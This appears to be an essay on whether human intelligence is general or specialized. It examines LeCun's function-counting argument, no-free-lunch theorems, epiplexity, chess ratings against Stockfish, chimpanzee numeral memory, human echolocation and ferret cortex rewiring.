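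The same case is also a problem for LeCun's argument, because someone can be terrible at running a chess engine and still be good at learning games. The 1,300 years show how badly a brain suits one method of playing chess, and people do not play that way. The same beginner, taught by a friend, could learn the rules in an afternoon and go on to learn draughts, bridge or a new version of chess. Legg and Hutter argue that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would need a lot of human help.

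### How far the dispute is about words

LeCun called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary, and much of it is. He and Hassabis both accept that finite systems have to specialize, that people with enough paper could in principle carry out any computation, and that Carlsen does not play perfect chess. LeCun won't call human intelligence "general" because of everything humans cannot do efficiently, while Hassabis does because of what brains could do in theory and what people have achieved in practice. If they replaced "general" with "universal" or "able to learn many new skills", depending on which they meant, much of the argument would disappear.

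It is therefore only partly fair to say that LeCun confuses two meanings. He knows that people use "general" to mean "human-level", and he objects to that usage. But in his reply to Hassabis, he argued that brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible computations, which is an argument against universal intelligence, not against broad learning. He would have to treat the two as the same to conclude from this that humans are not general in any useful sense. Hassabis makes a similar leap in the other direction, from being able to run any program to being able to learn anything.

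Goldfeder and colleagues argue that their complaint is more than semantic because the way a field words its goal affects what researchers try to build. That is a reason to choose words carefully, but the choice of words cannot settle how broadly humans learn.

Better vocabulary would not remove the disagreement on that question. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", and cannot adapt to a high level in many tasks outside it. Chollet also calls humans highly specialized, but he is struck by how far their abilities reach beyond the tasks that shaped them. People can learn linear algebra, for example, though their ancestors did not need it to survive. Either the range we evolved to address includes everything people have turned out to be able to learn, in which case Goldfeder and colleagues' claim can hardly be wrong, or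 humans learn a good deal outside it.

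## The argument from counting what a brain could compute

LeCun's mathematical argument compares the number of yes-or-no judgements anyone could in principle make about a visual scene with the number a human brain could ever make. His arithmetic is correct, but the result is much the same for every physical object, and nearly all the judgements that humans cannot make have no pattern for any mind to learn.

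### From two bits to a million

A Boolean function of two bits outputs yes or no for each of the four input patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible functions. One of them outputs yes only for 11, and another outputs yes for every pattern. Three bits form eight patterns and allow 2^8 = 256 functions. In general, n bits form 2^n patterns and allow 2^(2^n) functions. Each extra bit doubles the number of patterns and squares the number of functions. Four bits allow 65,536 functions, five allow more than 4 billion, and six allow about 18 billion billion.

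In his reply to Hassabis, LeCun applied this formula to the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain receives a pattern of a million bits, and recognizing a cat means answering yes to some patterns and no to the rest. There are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, a number with 301,030 digits that would fill about a hundred printed pages. The number of possible functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), or about 2^(10^301030), which has too many digits to print because the digit count is itself a 301,030-digit number.

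LeCun then estimated an upper limit on the number of functions a brain could compute. He assumed 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and allowed 32 bits to record the strength of each. A full record would take 3.2 × 10^15 bits, or about 400 terabytes. Two brains with identical records would compute the same function, so brains can compute at most 2^(3.2×10^15) functions. We can find the brain's share of all possible functions by subtracting the exponent of the total from this exponent. The total's exponent has 301,030 digits, and the subtraction changes only about the last 16 of them, so the brain's share is practically zero.

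Some of LeCun's inputs are debatable, but no plausible correction would change his conclusion. He left out which neurons each synapse joins. Since the brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, including this would take roughly another 37 bits per synapse and about double the number of bits needed to describe the brain, but the 32 bits he allowed for the strength of each synapse are probably more than necessary. Real nerve fibres also vary their rate of firing instead of switching on and off, so there are more possible functions than LeCun counted. Even if the brain took a million times as many bits to describe as he estimated, it could still compute only a negligible share of the possible functions.

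### Learning and external memory

LeCun's ceiling already includes everything that learning could achieve. Learning works by changing synapses, and he counted every possible setting of every synapse, including settings that no training would ever produce. A trained radiologist can make judgements about an X-ray that a child cannot, but the ceiling covers those too, because training only moves a brain from one of the counted settings to another.

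A person with a notebook is a larger system than a brain alone, and the notebook can be any size. With a long enough table of answers, that person could look up the value of any Boolean function, which fits LeCun's concession that humans with unlimited pens and paper are Turing-complete. But the table needs one entry for every input pattern, so its length doubles with each extra bit of input.

By this measure, the brain LeCun describes has a small capacity. Its 3.2 × 10^15 bits could hold the table for any function of 51 bits, which has about 2.3 × 10^15 entries, but not for every function of 52 bits. For comparison, a seven-by-seven grid of black or white squares has 49 bits. An exabyte of external storage, about 2,500 times the brain's capacity, would raise the limit only to 62 bits.

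| Storage | Capacity in bits | Most input bits for which it could hold any function |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop with one terabyte | 8 × 10^12 | 42 |
| One human brain, by LeCun's estimate | 3.2 × 10^15 | 51 |
| A data centre with one exabyte | 8 × 10^18 | 62 |
| Eight billion human brains | 2.6 × 10^25 | 84 |
| One bit in each of 10^80 atoms | 10^80 | 265 |

Paper helps much more when a function follows a rule. Anyone who knows long division can check on paper whether a 300-digit number is divisible by seven, even though the number is about a thousand bits long, far beyond anything in the table. The person can work out the answer with a short method instead of looking it up in a list.

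### The same count for any machine

The last row of the table is for a device that uses every atom in the observable universe. Based on a common estimate of the number of atoms, it could store an arbitrary function of 265 bits, enough for black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. LeCun helped create MNIST, a standard test of machine vision that consists of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Even in pure black and white, each image has 784 bits. No physical device could store an arbitrary function of images that size, yet small neural networks have read the digits with about 99% accuracy since the 1990s.

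The standard that led LeCun to call humans "ridiculously specialized" on the Lex Fridman Podcast gives the same result for every AI, including any world model his company might build, and for a computer the size of the universe. The count measures storage, so it puts a brain a little above a laptop and some way below a data centre, and it gives a blank hard disk the same score as a full one of the same size.

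LeCun could accept all this. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that machines can't be truly general either. But if everything that could exist is specialized in this sense, calling humans specialized doesn't distinguish them from anything. The counting argument shows that no brain could compute every function of a million bits, but neither LeCun nor Hassabis thought one could.

LeCun's count also includes differences that could never matter to a person, because it treats two functions as different if they disagree about a single pattern, even one that no eye will ever receive. Someone who judged a new image every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would make about 3.2 billion judgements. The brain in LeCun's argument could store a million times as many. That person would never reach the storage limit, and the difficulty would be judging each new image correctly before being told the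 answer.

### Functions without a pattern

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that for almost all functions of n bits, the size of the switching circuit needed to compute them grows roughly as 2^n/n. His proof also relies on counting. There are only so many ways to wire together a given number of parts, and there are far more functions than small circuits, so most functions need enormous ones. Shannon's circuits used relays like those in telephone exchanges, but the same reasoning applies to logic gates.

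A circuit can tell whether the number of ones among 30 bits is odd with fewer than two hundred gates, because that function has a pattern. Almost every other function of 30 bits requires at least tens of millions of gates, regardless of the circuit's depth. A typical function of a million bits requires more than 10^301,000 gates.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of pattern behind Legg and Hutter's weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that produces it. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter than the string itself. We can write any Boolean function as a string by listing its answers in order. A function with a million-bit input gives a string 2^1,000,000 bits long, and fewer than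 one in 10^29 strings of that length can be shortened by 100 bits or more.

For nearly every function in LeCun's count, the shortest description is more or less the full list of answers. Changing one pixel is as likely as not to reverse the answer, and knowing a billion of the answers would not help someone predict the next. Recognizing cats is different, because a picture of a cat with one pixel changed is still a picture of a cat. Computing a typical function in the count would amount to memorizing a list of coin tosses, and it is hard to see why failing to do that should count against human intelligence.

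### The no free lunch theorem

Like LeCun's count, the no free lunch theorem starts from the set of all possible functions. David Wolpert proved the version for learning in 1996. He showed that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% across all possible yes-or-no problems.

An example with three bits shows why. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for seven of the eight patterns, and all seven are yes. Two of the 256 possible functions fit those answers, one giving yes for the eighth pattern and the other giving no. If all 256 functions are equally likely, the eighth answer is as likely to be no as yes, though most people would guess yes. More data would not help with larger problems, because each pattern the learner has not seen would still be equally likely to be yes or no.

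The theorem depends on treating all problems as equally likely. As Goldblum and colleagues point out, this assumption guarantees in advance that examples carry no information about anything the learner has not seen. Yudkowsky had made much the same objection to Chollet's essay in 2017. Goldblum and colleagues turned it into a theorem about complexity. For yes-or-no questions with randomly chosen answers, it implies that with high probability

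$$\text{CE}(p) \ge \ln 2\left(1 - \frac{K(p) + \text{small terms}}{n}\right)$$

- $p$ is any classifier, meaning a rule that gives a probability for each answer.
- $\text{CE}(p)$ is its average error on the data, and $\ln 2$ is the error of pure guessing.
- $K(p)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the classifier.
- $n$ is the number of questions.

The fraction is the most by which a classifier can improve on guessing. If $K(p)$ is LeCun's figure of 3.2 × 10^15 bits and the classifier answers 10^18 random questions, the improvement is at most about 0.3%. Even that would come from memorizing answers, since there is no pattern to learn.

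A second version of the theorem does not rely on averages. For every learner, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. This holds for humans, but how much it matters depends on whether anyone ever encounters that problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no AI could be general in the sense of handling anything computable. They restate it in terms of energy, saying that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, which assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. But a single method can handle infinitely many tasks, as long multiplication does for pairs of numbers. Hassabis's concession was more careful. The Decoder reports that he spoke only of some specialization around "the target distribution", the range of problems a system is learning to solve.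 That range can still be very wide, and might include almost any problem with a reasonably simple pattern.

### The structured-world reply

Goldblum and colleagues think real problems do share simple patterns, and that this is why a single learner can handle many of them. They tested both halves of the claim. First they used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in table and image datasets. If the answers had been random, compression would have failed. For most of the datasets, the networks compressed the answers far below their original size.

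Goldblum and colleagues then tested convolutional networks on data they were not designed for. A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images, with built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Such assumptions are called an inductive bias, because they lead the network to prefer some solutions before it sees any data. The researchers took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image in which every pixel stood for one column, so neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. The networks still did well on new rows, and the researchers could explain almost all of this success by a general preference for simple rules.

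This result is relevant to LeCun's argument that the brain is specialized because he compared the visual cortex with a convolutional network. A system built for images can still do well at learning about airline delays, but it may not do as well as a network suited to tables, so specialization could still hurt its performance.

Language models also assign higher probabilities to simpler patterns. Goldblum and colleagues built number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured the probability that several versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew more complex. The largest version, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, had a stronger bias toward simple sequences than the smallest version.

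GPT-3 could have picked up that preference from the human text it was trained on, so the researchers also tested GPT-2, an older model, before any training. With their settings still random, the GPT-2 networks generated sequences of ten binary symbols, and repetitive ones such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 appeared far more often than chance would predict. Part of the preference therefore comes from the network's design, though training made it stronger.

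Goldblum and colleagues use a calculation to argue that a single program can choose its own method for each problem, although people often take the no free lunch theorem to mean that an expert must choose a specialist method each time. Suppose a program tries 100 million models and keeps whichever does best on 20,000 test questions. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's score on new questions will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. The program as a whole is then a single learner that can adapt its method to the problem.

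LeCun could object that people assembled these datasets because they thought they might be able to predict clicks, delays or the contents of photographs. If humans notice only the problems that suit them, a sample of their datasets will look orderly. The untrained networks partly avoid this problem, because their bias toward simplicity did not come from human data, but human engineers still designed them. The experiments show that one learner can succeed across many of the problems people care about, but not that people care about most of the problems that have a pattern.

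### Patterns that an observer cannot find

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so a string counts as simple if a short program produces it, even if that program would take a billion years to finish. A learner may therefore be unable to solve a problem that has a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers spend a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

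Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tried to measure what a learner with limited computing power can get out of data. They consider every program that can predict the data within a time limit T, and add two costs together: the length of the program, and the number of extra bits needed to record what it fails to predict. They then choose the program with the lowest total:

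$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P(X)] \right\}$$

Here $X$ is the data, $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs fast enough to qualify, and $|P|$ is the length of a program in bits. The length of the selected program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and measures the structure the learner can extract. The second cost is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the learner. A long run of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity and a great deal of entropy. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. Photographs of animals have a lot of structure to learn, but shuffling the pixels destroys it.

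The most useful example for LeCun's argument is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a much longer string of bits. The string has a very simple explanation, and anyone with the key can reproduce it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that a learner without the key will find almost no structure in the string if it is restricted to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

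This confirms part of what LeCun suspected, that thoroughly orderly data can look random to everyone who examines it. But the result applies to every learner within the time limit, whatever its design, so humans are no worse off than computers with the same limit. A faster machine may find a pattern in data that a slower mind has to treat as random. If there were many such cases, LeCun's claim would become specific to humans, but counting functions cannot show whether there are.

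Limited computing power can also lead a learner to find more structure. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid switches on or off according to a few simple rules about its neighbours. Shapes called gliders travel across the grid, though they are not in the rules. A computer with unlimited power could simulate every cell without needing the idea of a glider, but a limited observer does better by learning what gliders are and how they behave. Similarly, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero started from a short set of rules and learned superhuman strategies by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues count these strategies as new information created by computation. On this view, a limited mind develops some of its understanding because it has to find shortcuts.

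They estimate epiplexity in practice by tracking how a neural network's errors fall during training, and report that it helps explain why training on text carries over to other tasks more widely than training on images. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed and does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task. A high score would therefore not be enough to show that a learner is general.

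What a learner has to discover also depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets, where prices may partly come from fixed mechanisms that investors have to work out for themselves. A model can learn a lot from a simulator of a financial crisis, but if it is given the simulator's code, it may have little left to learn from the simulated prices. Similarly, a string of pseudorandom bits is no longer noise to someone who has the key.

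### Heat, entropy and the illusion of generality

In the 2019 interview, LeCun used a gas as an example of order that people may be unable to see. We can describe a container of gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, which follow a simple equation, but this description leaves out the position and momentum of every molecule. LeCun said that physicists call the missing information entropy, and that we experience it as heat. He thought it "very possible" that the molecules move in some strongly structured way that humans are "not wired to perceive".

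Heat and entropy are different quantities in physics, but treating entropy as missing information is standard. The entropy of a litre of air at room temperature is nearly 10^24 bits, enough to fill more than 200 million brains of the size LeCun assumed. The example shows vividly how little of the world anyone keeps track of. It is a weaker example of something humans cannot conceive of, because LeCun described the missing information exactly, as the position and momentum of each molecule. He raised the possibility of a hidden structure but offered no evidence for it.

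People can also understand many problems they cannot solve. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet most people can understand that problem within a few minutes. Anyone can also define a Boolean function that people have no hope of computing, by proposing to toss a coin to choose the output for each input pattern. LeCun equated the problems people can grasp with the ones they can think of, but if grasping a problem means being able to solve it, the two sets are very different.

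LeCun could correctly reply that describing a whole class of problems is easier than describing its members. A book of ten million bits can single out one of at most 2^(10^7) functions, which is again a negligible share of the total, so almost every function of a million bits will never have a description that a person could read. A precise mathematical counterpart is a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which Finzi and colleagues recall. Nearly all long strings have close to the maximum complexity, but within any given system of mathematics, nobody can prove that a particular string's complexity is above a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. LeCun made the connection himself in 2019, joking that every string is random except the ones you can write down.

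Humans have proved that there are problems nobody can conceive of individually. But the problems whose existence follows from counting are the patternless functions, and we lose no understanding by missing them. For the illusion claim to be interesting as a claim about humans, there would have to be problems with a pattern that some other feasible mind could use but that we could not even describe.

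We cannot tell from our sense of being general whether such problems exist. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute that feeling to blind spots we cannot perceive. People might well feel general whether they had large blind spots or hardly any, so the feeling is poor evidence of generality. But that does not show that we are narrow. Hassabis pointed to chess, science and aircraft as evidence, not to how general people feel.

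People also find blind spots that they cannot perceive directly. Each eye has one where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People don't notice it in daily life, but anyone can find it by closing one eye, staring at a fixed point and moving a small mark to the side until it disappears. People have used instruments and mathematics to find much larger gaps, such as the light that our eyes cannot detect. There may be other gaps that we will never find, but those cannot serve as evidence that humans are narrower than other minds. That evidence has to come from tasks that we can describe and that something else can do better.

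## Comparing humans with chess programs and other animals

Chess is the easiest such task to study, because people and programs both have ratings and games have clear results. According to The Decoder, LeCun explained human weakness at chess by saying, "We just don't have enough memory capacity to do breadth-first tree exploration". The tree is all the ways a game could continue, and a breadth-first search examines every position at one depth before going deeper. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so the next two moves by each player can go in about 1.5 million ways, and the next three in about 1.8 billion.

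Nobody can do this in their head, and computers cannot do it for long either, because the list of positions soon outgrows any memory. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, saves memory by following one line of play to some depth before starting on the next, and it drops a line once it finds a reply that refutes it. Its main advantage over people is speed, since it examines millions of positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017 even though it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second, but its neural network was better at picking out the moves worth considering. Grandmasters also consider just a few moves at a time and choose them by experience, but they search far less than either program, and their judgement is probably worse than AlphaZero's.

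### How far behind Carlsen is

ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Carlsen at 2804 in December 2026, his lowest rating since November 2010 but still the highest of any human. CCRL (2026), a group that ranks chess programs by playing them against each other, gave Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3792 for fast games in May. A list in TalkChess' *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* has the newer Stockfish 18 at 3804, exactly 1,000 points above Carlsen. The rating system turns a gap of $d$ points into an expected score for the weaker player, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

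$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

For a gap of 1,000 points, $E$ is about 0.003. Carlsen could expect roughly one draw in 160 games and no wins.

That figure is only a rough guide, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other programs. Even among programs, ratings vary from list to list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 4093 in another. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped to develop the program Komodo, argues in TalkChess' *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* that tests between programs overstate how far apart they would be on the human scale.

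Handicap games avoid this problem because a person plays in them. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, who is now 12 points behind Carlsen, played 16 blitz games against a version of the program Leela that started each game without one of its knights. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost 14–2. By the same formula, an opponent rated about 340 points above him would be expected to win by that score. Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela gave up a rook. These were fast games, which suit computers, and The Spectator Australia notes that the developers had tuned this version to play without the knight. Still, a knight is normally a decisive advantage between good players. By March 2026 the developers wanted harder tests. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), they offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead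 over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight.

So LeCun is right about the size of the gap. Goldfeder and colleagues go further, saying that Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess", since playing much better is not difficult "from a computational perspective". It may not be difficult now, but a computer took about thirty years to become the world's best player after Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in the 1960s that it would happen within ten. LeCun himself recalled Minsky's prediction on the podcast.

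Their standard is also no more objective than a comparison with other people, because it compares players with the best programs of the day, which keep improving. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but would lose badly to Stockfish, so by this standard it was good at chess then and is bad at it now, even though its code hasn't changed. By the same standard, human players became bad at chess at some point in the 1990s without playing any worse. An objective standard would be perfect play, but computers have worked that out only for positions with seven or fewer pieces. Nobody knows how far Stockfish falls short of it over a whole game.

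### Hassabis's reply about inventing chess

Hassabis replied that people invented chess and play it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This changes the question from how well people play to how they can play at all. The change is fair, because LeCun's claim is about the breadth of human intelligence.

The weak point in the reply is that people invented chess for people. Players have kept the games they can manage and changed the ones they found dull. In the fifteenth century, for example, they gave the queen and bishop their modern powers, which made the game much faster. Chess therefore suits human abilities better than a game with randomly chosen rules would, and success at it is weaker evidence of breadth than Hassabis implies. His other example, the 747, does not have this weakness, because nobody chose the laws of aerodynamics so that people could learn them, and none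 of our ancestors survived by understanding lift. LeCun could still object that thousands of engineers built the 747 using centuries of other people's science, so it is evidence of what humans can do together rather than what one brain can do alone.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

The best-known case of an animal beating humans at a mental task comes from Kyoto University. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes how three chimpanzee mothers and their young were taught to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. The researchers then compared the best mother, Ai, and the best of the young, her son Ayumu, with nine university students on a harder version. Five numerals appeared in random places and turned into white squares after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals.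 The shortest time is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. Touching the squares at random would get one trial in 120 right.

At 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80% of trials right, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed close to 80%. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

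Their own data give some reason for doubt, because Ai did worse than the average student. The bigger problem is that the students scored poorly because they had not yet learned the skill. Each student had one session, while each chimpanzee had ten test sessions of 50 trials after long training on similar tasks. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both matched Ayumu's 79% at the shortest time. Cook and Wilson reported in 2010 that two people with the same training as Ayumu reached 93% and 97%. Four people are too few to show what most humans could do, but enough to show that the task is within human ability.

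### Learning to echolocate

Goldfeder and colleagues chose a safer example, echolocation, and claimed only that humans cannot do it "at a high level". People can do it at some level. In *Human click-based echolocation* (2021), Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues trained 14 sighted and 12 blind people, aged 21 to 79, to judge their surroundings from the echoes of their own mouth clicks. The training took 20 sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks, and the sighted people wore blindfolds when they practised outdoors.

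| Task | First session | After training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two discs is larger | 54% correct | 79% correct | 50% |
| Say which of four ways a board is turned | 38% correct | 69% correct | 25% |
| Find the end of a virtual maze | 119 seconds | 48 seconds | – |

The first two rows compare the first session with the twentieth. The maze times compare the first with the fourteenth, after which the researchers made the mazes harder. They also had the learners guess the larger disc without clicking, and those guesses stayed at chance throughout, so the improvement came from the echoes. In the last two sessions the learners did about as well in new mazes as in familiar ones, which suggests they had not simply memorized routes.

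Norman and colleagues also tested seven blind experts who had used clicks every day for more than ten years. The three experts who did the disc task got 91% right from a metre away, better than either group of learners. The sighted learners were faster than the experts in the mazes, taking 41 seconds against 67, but the learners had done fourteen sessions and the experts only one. Some of the difference came from practice at the test itself, as with Ayumu and the students. Three months after the training, all 12 blind learners said it had improved their mobility.

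None of them could catch a moth in the dark, as many bats can, but much of that gap comes from differences in ears and mouths. A bat calling at 50 kilohertz produces sound waves about 7 millimetres long. Human clicks are mostly at a few kilohertz, with waves around ten centimetres long, which reflect poorly from anything as small as a moth. More intelligence would not help a person hear such a faint echo. People can also get around the limit with equipment, as engineers have built sonar that works at a bat's frequencies. The example supports the claim that humans cannot do everything well. It is weak evidence about how widely they can learn, and 40 to 60 hours of training gave these people a useful skill that most humans never try.

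### Moravec's paradox and robots

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers do better at chess than at walking. The roboticist Hans Moravec offered an evolutionary explanation in the 1980s. Perception and movement have evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people use these skills without conscious effort, whereas abstract reasoning evolved recently and takes effort.

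LeCun uses the paradox to criticize the AI industry and to argue against the idea of general intelligence. He tells the industry that computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what any cat can. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LeCun was still arguing that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Goldfeder and colleagues make the argument against general intelligence, saying that the paradox "clearly illustrates the illusion of our generality".

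Moravec's paradox shows that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes, but it is weaker evidence that human intelligence is specialized. Researchers noticed the paradox by comparing a few striking tasks, such as chess and walking, and many other tasks don't fit the pattern. For example, factoring a very large number had no survival value, and it is hard for both people and ordinary computers. How hard a task is for a machine also depends on the data available to engineers. They could train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, but they have no comparable record of what hands feel as they fold a shirt.

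Driving is a useful test because it requires perception and quick reactions, but humans did not evolve to do it. By late 2025, Waymo's driverless cars were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in parts of several American cities. Household robots were much further behind. When 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot, the company planned to have people control it remotely for chores the robot had not learned. Driverless cars therefore weaken the claim that machines cannot handle the physical world, but household robots still support it because they must do many different tasks rather than one.

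How people learn to drive matters more for LeCun's view of humans. Most teenagers learn in a few dozen hours, using eyes and reflexes that evolved for other purposes to control a vehicle that moves many times faster than anyone can run. Driving, like linear algebra, is hard to fit into the range of tasks that people evolved to perform.

### Measuring breadth as well as peak performance

Kevin Mayer set a decathlon world record of 9,126 points in 2018. He ran the 1,500 metres in 4 minutes 36 seconds, 70 seconds slower than the world record, and he would have lost to specialists in the other nine events too. People still consider him an all-round athlete. Generalists have to divide their time and effort among many skills, so we should expect them to lose to specialists.

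Stockfish's superiority over Carlsen at chess likewise does little to show whether humans are general or specialized, however large the gap is. The best human would lose to a program that only plays chess if humans were highly general, and also if they were narrowly specialized in something other than chess. Adding other specialists, such as calculators and bats, does not help either, because humans would be expected to lose to them under both theories.

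A measure of breadth would have to count the tasks a person or program can do, or learn to do, to a set standard, and the count depends heavily on that standard. Humans match the best known performer on fewer tasks every year, as engineers build better machines. But they reach ordinary competence, such as playing a sound game of chess or finding the way around a building, on a very large number of tasks, while Stockfish reaches it on one. Goldfeder and colleagues' phrase "at a high level" sets the standard near the top, and much of their conclusion follows from that choice.

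Someone also has to choose the tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no neutral way to weight them. But if one system can do everything another can and more, it is broader under any weighting. If the standard is ordinary competence, a person is broader than Stockfish in this way, because a person can play chess and do other things too. A person and a bat can each do things the other cannot, so ranking them would require a judgement about which tasks matter.

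Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to judge AI by its adaptability, meaning the range of tasks it can learn and the time it takes to learn them. They criticize definitions based only on performance, yet their case against Carlsen is based only on performance. Adaptability is a better measure, but it makes the result less clear. AlphaZero went from the bare rules to superhuman chess in hours, far faster than any child. But it played 44 million games against itself to do so, which would take a person more than 800 years at ten minutes a game. Carlsen became a grandmaster at 13. AlphaZero thus learned in less time but from far more games than a human needs, and neither comparison covers what else the learner could pick up.

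A task would be stronger evidence for LeCun if it had a pattern that another learner picks up readily but people cannot begin to learn, even with the same information and plenty of practice. The numeral task seemed to meet this standard until people practised it.

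## How far biology and experience fix what a brain can learn

LeCun's scrambled optic nerve may be a task of that kind. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined cutting the nerve and fitting a device that passes each fibre's signal to a different fibre on the brain's side. The brain would still receive everything the eye sends, but in a fixed, random order. He said there was "no way in hell" the visual cortex would learn to see as well with the device as without it, "even if I do this to you in infancy". Nobody has tried this on a person, but experiments with ferrets, blind people and neural networks each test part of the idea.

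### Why neighbouring points belong together

Nerve fibres carry signals from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Other fibres carry the signals on to the primary visual cortex. These connections preserve the layout of the scene, so neighbouring points in the scene activate neighbouring neurons in the cortex. Each neuron there receives input from a small patch of the scene and exchanges signals mostly with nearby neurons.

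This wiring suits the world because nearby points usually belong to the same object, and an edge is a line of adjacent points. A neuron that receives only a small patch can learn to respond to an edge at a particular angle. The wiring is an inductive bias because, before any experience, it leads the cortex to respond to patterns among neighbouring points and mostly ignore combinations of distant ones. If the million fibres formed a square grid, a patch of 21 by 21 fibres would contain fewer than 100,000 pairs to compare, while the whole grid would contain about 500 billion.

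The device would turn this advantage into a handicap. Only about one in 2,300 of a point's former neighbours would still be in the 21-by-21 patch around it. A neuron would receive 441 signals from all over the scene, so it would have no edge to detect.

LeCun overstated slightly when he said neurons connect only locally. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, traced the neurons connected to single small spots in the visual cortex of ferrets and found them spread over areas nearly five millimetres long. Later visual areas combine signals from much of the scene. Signals from former neighbours would therefore meet somewhere in the brain, though probably too late for the stage that detects edges to use them.

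Growing nerve fibres find their places partly by following chemical markers, and in some animals experience cannot correct the result. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The fibres grew back to their original targets, so a frog that saw a fly above it struck downwards, and it never learned to correct the error. People who wear goggles that turn the view upside down learn to get around within days. But the goggles keep neighbouring points in the image next to each other, so adapting to them is a much easier problem than the one LeCun described.

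### Ferrets that saw with the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The researchers cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the thalamus in newborn ferrets, and fibres from the retina grew into the vacant space. Existing connections then carried the visual signals from there to the auditory cortex.

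In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported a test of what these ferrets perceived. If activity in the auditory cortex always produces a sensation of sound, a flash of light should have seemed to them like a noise. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain, and trained the ferrets to go one way when shown a light on the normal side and the other way when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side alone, and the ferrets went the way they had learned for light. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could no longer reliably detect those lights.

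The cells in the rewired auditory cortex had come to resemble visual cells. Sharma and colleagues found that they responded to edges at particular angles as selectively as cells in normal visual cortex do. Roe's earlier study, *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, had found much the same mix of cell types in the two cortices.

But the rewired cortex processed vision less well than normal visual cortex does. The ferrets could use it to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but they couldn't make out stripes as fine as those they could see normally. Edge-detecting cells in visual cortex usually form pinwheels, with cells for every angle grouped around a central point. Sharma and colleagues counted 4.5 pinwheel centres per square millimetre in three normal ferrets and only 1.1 in the auditory cortex of four rewired ones, where the arrangement was also less regular. According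 to the Pallas lab, a later study found that rewiring impaired the auditory cortex's remaining ability to process sound.

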